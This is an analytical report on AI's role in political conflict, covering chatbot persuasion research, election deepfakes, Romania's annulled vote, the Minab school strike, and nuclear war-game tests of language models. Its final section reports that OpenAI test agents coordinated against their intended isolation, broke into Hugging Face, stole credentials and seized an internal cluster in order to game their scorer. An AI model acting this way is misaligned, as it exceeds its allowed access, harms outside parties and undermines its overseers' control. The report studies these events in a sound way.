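A 3.9-point shift on a 100-point preference scale does not mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas researchers paid the participants in the experiments, who also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Suppose 5% of the other side's supporters talk to the chatbot a month before the election, and a third of the 3.9-point effect lasts until polling day. The average shift across all those supporters is then about 0.07 points.

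*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) strengthened the evidence on capability. It found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. A typed conversation probably suits a machine that can produce relevant facts in seconds, so the result might not extend to a debate in a hall or an argument between friends.

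The greater danger may come from chatbots that people already use for other things. Hundreds of millions of people use one every week, so the developer of a popular chatbot would not need to recruit people to influence them. It could push all its users in the same direction at once by changing how the chatbot answers political questions. This would be a common-mode failure, and individual users would probably not notice it.

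### More facts and more falsehoods

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Asking a model to provide information made it 27% more persuasive than asking it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is somewhat uncertain. The estimated correlation is 0.76, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

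The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When asked for information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. That alone would mean at least two and a half times as many false claims, and the error rate also rose.

The chatbots' false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. David Rand, who worked on both of the large 2025 studies, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A model that has to keep producing new arguments may run out of good ones and start producing false ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that chatbots made less accurate claims when they supported right-wing positions,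 even when researchers had told them to be truthful.

### Chatbots that correct beliefs or reduce division

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. This effect lasted longer than the political persuasion did, perhaps because the model responded to each person's reasons.

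AI can also help groups agree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that used the opinions of people in a small group to draft a statement they might all support, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Across experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Similarly, an AI tool combined citizens' proposals in the Taiwanese assembly on fake advertisements. In both cases people had agreed to discuss a problem together, which is much easier than getting hostile groups to meet.

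Chatbots without special instructions to persuade also seem fairly good at resisting false claims in text. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the fakes themselves. Voters would therefore probably be more likely to get a useful correction about a rumour than about a fake photograph.

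### AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026

The Social Science Research Council concludes that AI did not change the outcome of the 2024 American elections. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute likewise found almost no evidence of an effect in the European elections it studied. Many commentators had expected large numbers of convincing fakes, but the Council concludes that many of the predicted threats did not appear in large volumes. There were some serious incidents, including an automated phone call in a cloned voice of President Biden that told people not to vote in a primary.

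One explanation is that false stories could spread without AI. Trump repeated a false story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets, and AI-generated pictures illustrated it, but the story was already circulating without them. Precautions may also have helped. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* notes that Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI and that TikTok automatically labelled some AI-generated content. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* lists self-serving claims by industry, academics and experts among the possible reasons the predictions were so alarming.

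Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* explains that researchers have lost much of their access to data on what people see on social media, so the absence of evidence of harm is less reassuring than it sounds. Researchers can count publicly known fakes more easily than they can measure private messages or small changes in opinion.

By the American midterms of November 2026, campaigns were using AI much more openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 advertisements made or altered with AI by early September, most of them supporting Republicans (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By October the count had reached 220 and spending had passed $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). Over 70% of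 the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

The AI-generated advertisements apparently achieved little. Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes heavy Republican losses and notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas for the Democrats. These results count against the idea that whoever uses the most AI wins, but they are weak evidence about the advertisements' effect, since Republicans might have lost by more without them.

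A Pew survey found that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that about 92% to 95% of chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate, with lower accuracy in Spanish. If everyone in that 8% had asked one such question, about four to six adults in every thousand would have received a wrong answer. That could matter in a very close race, especially if the errors fell mostly on one group.

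AI could still affect elections by making people distrust real evidence. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters would doubt genuine images as well as believe fake ones. Election officials told researchers they also worry about this loss of trust. Nobody has shown how much distrust grew during the midterms. Counting fakes can't measure it, because a politician can dismiss a real recording as AI without anyone making a fake.

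Campaigns are also trying to influence chatbots' answers about candidates. Xinhua describes CampSight, a left-wing group's platform that tracks models' answers about issues and candidates and recommends ways to influence those answers. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation has published research on which sources models cite most often. If these efforts succeed, false claims could pass from campaigns through models to voters, much as in the belief-and-retraining loop that Bos and Bosi describe.

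### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the main disputed exception. The far-right politician Călin Georgescu had about 1% support a month before the first round of the 2024 presidential election, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*. He campaigned almost entirely on social media. On 24 November he came first with 23%, four points ahead of the centrist Elena Lasconi, according to GZERO Media's *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election*. The constitutional court annulled the result on 6 December, two days before the runoff.

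The court acted after Romania declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. The documents alleged manipulation of voters through social media, illegal campaign financing on TikTok and cyberattacks from abroad, with suspected Russian involvement, according to Solea's *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*. The investigative news outlet VSquare reports that TikTok's algorithm classed openly political posts from accounts linked to Georgescu as entertainment, so the posts kept circulating on election day. If the report is right, this misclassification was a failure of technical robustness.

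People also worked to manipulate the ranking. VSquare describes a network of fake accounts that relied more on comments than on videos, and a Telegram channel that told volunteers how to get around the algorithm's settings. Engagement ranking rewards comments, so a few thousand people or bots could make a video look popular enough for the software to recommend it to many more. Muno (2024) notes in *Romania* that other leading politicians also used TikTok, but none reached nearly as many people.

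TikTok's ranking could have put Georgescu in the runoff without persuading most of his voters. The third-placed candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, received about 19%, so Georgescu would have missed the runoff if he had received roughly four points less, which is only about a sixth of his rise from 1% to 23%.

But no good estimate exists of how many votes the ranking brought him. TikTok called reports about its role misleading and pointed out that most candidates campaigned there and on other platforms. His support extended well beyond the young. Just under a third of voters aged 18 to 24 chose him, compared with 23% of all voters. If that age group cast 10% of the votes, he would still have won about 22% of everyone else. Older Romanians use TikTok too, so his support among them does not rule out a large effect.

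In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop complicated the official account by reporting that tax investigators had traced one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to payments from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party in the governing coalition. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone. It also noted how hard it is to prove that online campaigning changed a result.

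The repeat election in May 2025 suggests that much of the discontent was real. The authorities had barred Georgescu, but George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% in the first round before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest. Some of Simion's support may have come from anger at the annulment, which cancelled more than nine million votes, so his result does not show how Georgescu would have done without TikTok.

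The annulment stopped a candidate who may have benefited from illegal manipulation, but it also gave his supporters a reason to believe that the establishment would not let them win. TikTok's records could help settle the dispute by showing how many views of Georgescu's videos came from recommendations and how far fake comments increased those recommendations. Linking those views to votes would still require comparing places that were similar except for their use of TikTok.

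### Small average effects and rare events

An election adds up everyone's choices, so a feed or chatbot's influence on the result depends mostly on its average effect on voters. A small average effect can decide a close race. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. But a shift of a tenth of a percentage point will not change the winner unless the race is very close.

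Riots and massacres depend much more on a small number of extreme people. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve, and only people more than four standard deviations above the average, about 32 in a million, are ready to commit violence. If everyone becomes more hostile by a tenth of a standard deviation, that number rises by half, to about 48. Piccardi and colleagues measured a two-degree shift, which would be about a tenth of a standard deviation if people's ratings have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees.

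The effect on extreme people could also be zero, because someone who already hates the other side may have little room to hate it more. Or it could be much larger than the average. An average shift of two degrees could mean that everyone moved two degrees, or that 5% of people moved 40 degrees and the rest did not move.

A larger survey would not easily solve the problem either. About 18 in every million residents of England and Wales faced charges over the 2024 riots. A random sample the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' would contain about one of them, and a sample of 1,256 would most likely contain none. People close to violence may also be less willing to install a researcher's browser extension.

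Crowds add another difficulty because people react to one another. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on, so everyone ends up rioting. But if the second person waits for two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots, even though the crowd's average willingness to riot is almost the same.

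A small average effect in an experiment therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on violence, but it isn't evidence of one. Better studies have to measure violence directly and compare whole communities, as Müller and Schwarz did in Germany. Such comparisons include people who would never join an experiment and capture the effects that people in a community have on one another.

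## AI-assisted targeting and the school strike in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. That day American forces used an AI-enabled system called Maven to help them strike more than 1,000 targets. A single wrong entry in a target database may have been enough to cause the school strike, whereas a riot requires many people to take part. War between states is the most extreme form of political confrontation, so the case may show how confrontation affects the checks that should catch such errors.

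### From sensor data to a strike

The US defence department started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The software company Palantir is the main contractor for its best-known product, the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from an American think tank, describes a single map-based program that replaces eight or nine separate systems. In outline, it works like this:

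1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
3. An officer selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel.
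4. The officer orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

Maven also includes a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the time. The model answers officers' questions in plain English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

Fixed sites such as military bases usually enter the process much earlier. According to Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, specialists add them to a target database, often years ahead, and an entry may then go unchecked until planners consider a strike. Planners can then use Maven, with or without Claude, to turn the database into a list sorted by, for example, the probability of destroying each target. Lawyers review the targets and a senior commander approves them, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). A person therefore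 approves every strike, but may rely on a description that is ten years old.

### How much time a reviewer has

CSIS calls 1,000 targets in 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It also cites exercises from 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. It does not compare how often the two groups chose the wrong target.

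Nobody has published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets. The table assumes that each reviewer works for 12 hours and does nothing else.

| Reviewers | Targets | Working time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 20 | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 24 hours |

If two people have to check each target independently, each person has half as long. A single commander who approved all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have 86 seconds for each.

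These figures probably overstate the time pressure for fixed sites, because planners can check those before a war starts. If 50 analysts had spent two 40-hour weeks rechecking 1,000 entries, they would have had four hours for each, which should be enough to look at a recent satellite image and notice a playground. So the pace of the first day alone does not explain why nobody caught the error.

The pace of strikes determines how many entries need checking. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a target database are now civilian buildings, and that a careful review catches 90% of them. A force that strikes 100 targets then hits 0.1 civilian buildings on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 hits one. If a hurried review catches only half of the errors, the averages rise to 0.5 and 5. Striking 1,000 targets instead of 100 adds 0.9 wrong strikes and hurrying the review adds 0.4, but doing both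 adds 4.9. This is coupled amplification, and it can happen even if the AI makes no mistakes.

### What is established

The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the building gained its own fence between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers had been removed, and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

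28 February was a school day. When staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to collect their children, and some children were still waiting when the strike came. *Pentagon stays quiet about attack on Iranian school* (Frankel, 2026) reports that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base beside the school, and the United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawks.

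The death toll is less certain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts it at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. In July there was still no complete public list of the dead.

There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike, although its government had not formally accepted responsibility by late November. The evidence about why the strike happened is much weaker.

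### What unnamed officials told the press

In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. Other anonymous sources disagreed about what the Americans thought they were hitting. One told The Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby.

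An American official told Frankel that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed targets did not know. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes at the site, but nobody updated the database.

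The most serious allegation is that commanders ignored warnings. Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that intelligence on possible targets was years out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If this is true, the software's warning worked and people overrode it.

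The officials' accounts of AI's role have changed. In March they told The New York Times that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a target list. But by September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) was reporting a finding by Pentagon investigators that reliance on AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike.

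Later press accounts blamed "over-reliance on AI", which could mean several things. Claude may have moved the school up a list, officers may have trusted what they saw in Maven without checking it, or planners may have taken on more targets than they could verify. Without the investigators' report, outsiders can't tell which of these happened, if any, or whether AI helped cause the strike.

### What Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon have said

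Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. His uncertainty is plausible because Maven runs on classified networks, but it means Anthropic could not say whether Claude had contributed to one of the deadliest targeting errors in decades.

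Anthropic's contract terms would probably not have prevented the strike. They ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but people approved the targets in Iran. The Pentagon wanted to replace those terms with permission for "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

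According to Anthropic's lawyers, the attack on Iran began within hours, reportedly with Claude's help. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, later explained that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models, which is an example of depth of use. The Pentagon has since found at least one replacement. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* describes a legal brief in which the government says Maven now uses Grok for operations against Iran.

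The Pentagon has said very little about the cause. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That does not settle whether those humans had accurate information or enough time. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

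### Denials and reactions

A week after the strike, Trump said Iran had done it. Lowell traces this claim to an early CIA assessment that the missile's fins looked too low for a Tomahawk. The CIA realised its mistake within 24 hours, after seeing videos from other angles, but Trump had already settled on the explanation and repeated it. Central Command declined to endorse the claim, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Refuses to Endorse Trump Claim That Iran Bombed Girls’ School* (2026).

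In July Trump suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated", the kind of dismissal that experts worried about before the midterms.

In March, the UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on the strike. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) called for an investigation into a potential war crime, and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the United States to conduct one. Armed forces have to take precautions to protect civilians whatever tools they use, so the case for an investigation does not depend on AI. The alleged warnings could matter more, because ignoring an alert is harder to defend than never having seen one. In November, Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council that advances in military technology increase the risks of escalation and miscalculation. Iran would presumably have condemned the strike just as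 strongly if the United States had planned it without AI.

At home, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services and intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information. Trump and his vice-president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's midterm losses, but no evidence separates the effect of the school strike from that of the war as a whole. In Kasirzadeh's model, military uses of AI feed back into politics, and here they did so mostly through the dispute over blame.

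### Would it have happened without AI?

The Minab strike could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had relied on old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of an arms agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were overworked. The planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Apart from the death toll, this closely resembles what officials describe in Minab.

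AI could still have made a large difference by making the strike happen sooner. At 10:15 that morning, Iranian state media announced that all schools would close, and the provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. If a slower campaign had reached the compound a day later with the same wrong database entry, it would probably have destroyed an empty school. But Iran's navy was one of Trump's priorities, so the naval base was quite possibly among the first 100 targets. In that case, a force without Maven could have hit the school at the same hour.

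The war only partly excuses the lack of checking. Once fighting starts, a delay may give the enemy time to move or hide. However, the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades and helped choose the day it began, and the school had been visible from space for about ten years.

Cuts to the staff who protect civilians may also have played a part. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the office that worked on updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders polled in 2025 wanted to keep the wider programme intact. But Wes Bryant, who joined the office in 2024, told Frankel that the list was already well known to be out of date. The cuts therefore stopped updates that were under way, though the office might not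 have reached Minab in time anyway.

There is better evidence that politics interfered after the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always conducts a detailed review of a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one for Minab. Cohen's sources said senior leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when such a review contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. They also said Central Command had locked away interviews that could have helped commanders avoid the same mistake as they continued launching strikes. Another US official disputed part of this account and said the Pentagon had meant its independent investigation to replace the usual review.

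This is the link in the toy loop where conflict blocks repair. The conflict here was as much between the administration and its own intelligence agency as between America and Iran. It is not known whether the blocked repair led to more mistaken strikes.

Some remedies are technically easy. Computer vision could be used to compare every old database entry with a recent image and keep any site that had changed off the target list until someone checked it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. If Maven's records show when each target was added to the list and how long each reviewer spent on it, they could settle much of the argument about AI's role.

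### Language models in simulated crises

Before the Minab strike, leaders had already decided to go to war, and AI helped their officers carry it out. Leaders might also ask a language model whether to escalate, and several researchers have tested how models behave in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

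At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as a stated deadline approached.

One objection is that nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat the task as fiction, in which a nuclear crisis rarely ends with a quiet compromise. Human players can be reckless in war games too, yet no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, so the 95% could partly reflect the rules rather than the models.

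An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose. The broad agreement is only mildly reassuring, because a single action in a crisis can matter more than the general approach.

The lack of stakes in war games is also a weaker objection for models than for people. A general who is careless in a game may become careful when lives are at stake, but a model has nothing at stake even when it advises a real government. It might behave differently if it could tell a real crisis from an exercise, though nobody can test that safely. Researchers can test how a model's advice affects the people who would make the decision, by giving it to half of a group of officers in the same war game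 and comparing how often each half escalates.

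## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, 2026

The language models in Payne's war games could only escalate a fictional crisis. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. These agents were more capable than any system in the earlier cases. People had worried about this kind of failure for years, but it caused almost no known harm to the public.

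### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Tens of thousands of agents took part. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI later let in investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At most about 6% of the agents communicated at all, but so many were running that this small share was enough for a coordinated campaign.

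The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked, so that they could fool it. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

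Tasks that may have had no solution were a large part of the problem. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. This was a failure of technical robustness, because a reliable system would have reported that it was stuck. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent.

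METR's account is the best available, but OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators covered and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Other companies had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. Since these companies train and test their models in similar ways, the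 break-ins look more like a common-mode failure than bad luck at one company.

### What they damaged

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied some of the company's private code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that users download. According to the security firm Elastic's summary of a later company timeline, the only customer content the agents reached was solutions to security tests, in five datasets.

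OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. They also caused an outage inside OpenAI and later took control of one of its research clusters, which the company had to rebuild. OpenAI says its customer data and products were unaffected.

These findings come mostly from the two companies, and both had reason to hope for reassuring results. METR did not examine how far the intrusion went. But Hugging Face, as the victim, had little reason to protect OpenAI, and outside forensic specialists worked on its investigation.

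### Who noticed, and when

Fast detection explains part of the containment, but the credit belongs to Hugging Face. OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and getting disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they advise that the test need not stop |
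| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline, fixes some flaws and restarts the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

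According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and staff correctly traced the activity behind the alert to the test but didn't think it was serious enough to stop. The company has since told staff to pause an activity after its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have helped in June only if someone had classed the alert as severe, and the staff's mistake was to underestimate how serious it was.

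Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it about the agents. People familiar with OpenAI's methods told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

A rough comparison of the two companies suggests that the agents did not simply run out of things to try. At Hugging Face, where security staff were responding, the agents lost their access after about two days. Inside OpenAI, where nobody yet understood what was going on, they were still gaining access on 19 July. However, many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why, so some of the drop in activity may have had nothing to do with Hugging Face's defences.

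OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, which makes this incident easier to detect than a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

### Low dependence on both sides

OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype by 25 July. It had only a handful of users, all inside the company, and nobody depended on it, so no hospital or ministry had to find a replacement. The Pentagon, by contrast, could not easily replace Claude during the war on Iran.

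The public did not depend much on Hugging Face either. If the site had gone down for a week, developers would have been annoyed and some products might have broken, but people would still have received their wages and medicines. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a similar breach at a bank or hospital could have been much worse.

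The break-in could still have caused serious harm, because many organisations build on models they download from Hugging Face, and a hidden change to a popular model could have reached thousands of them. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's own code, but it never reached the live service. Low dependence on the site would have made an outage tolerable, but it doesn't explain why the agents left the public models alone.

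### Restraint and luck

The most likely reason the agents left the models alone is that sabotage would not have helped them pass the test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed.

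Some agents also refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", and others objected to particular tactics. Another agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". As in Granovetter's imaginary crowd, seeing others act drew in agents that would not have started alone.

OpenAI found that its usual product set-up and instructions can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on this test. So the behaviour depended heavily on conditions the company had chosen. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), objected to describing the agents as acting on their own, because switching off safeguards is a human decision.

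Luck mattered most in who the victim was. Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, and its own AI tools raised the alarm. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety rules, which couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the work. It then used an open Chinese model on its own computers and did in hours what it says would usually take days. A regional hospital or a town council could probably not have done this. Capability helped both the attack and the defence, but it helped the defence only because the victim knew how to use it.

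One incident is not enough to test any of these explanations properly. It would help if companies logged all such incidents, as METR suggests. If break-ins lasted longer and did more damage when the victims were less expert, that would support the explanation based on defences. If they were equally harmless, the agents' limited aims would look more important.

### From a "warning shot" to a lawsuit

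At first the two companies mostly cooperated. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and saw no malicious intent on their part, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", published a technical report and paused part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

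Others wanted the government to step in. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation studies the behaviour of AI agents, told Reuters that companies racing one another would not invest enough in security without oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that opponents replied that controls would only hamper American firms while powerful Chinese models were free to download. Both sides could cite the incident, since American safeguards had failed to contain the attackers and then hindered the defenders.

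On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state considers the company's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

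The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That number means little unless we know how serious the others were. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is roughly true, but it is a poor defence for ignoring an alert two weeks before the break-in.

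### Is the conflict producing correction?

Conflict over AI followed party lines less closely than most American disputes. In surveys Pew Research Center published in 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. They differed more on regulation, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusting the United States to regulate AI well. The surveys predate the break-in, and opinion may have changed since.

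Politicians and activists also crossed party lines. Bonta is a Democrat, but Florida's Republican attorney general had sued OpenAI first, over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In October 2025, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden, both signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

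The main disagreement was within each party, between people who wanted stronger controls and people who feared losing a race with China. So neither party had much reason to defend OpenAI just because the other was attacking it, which probably made correction easier.

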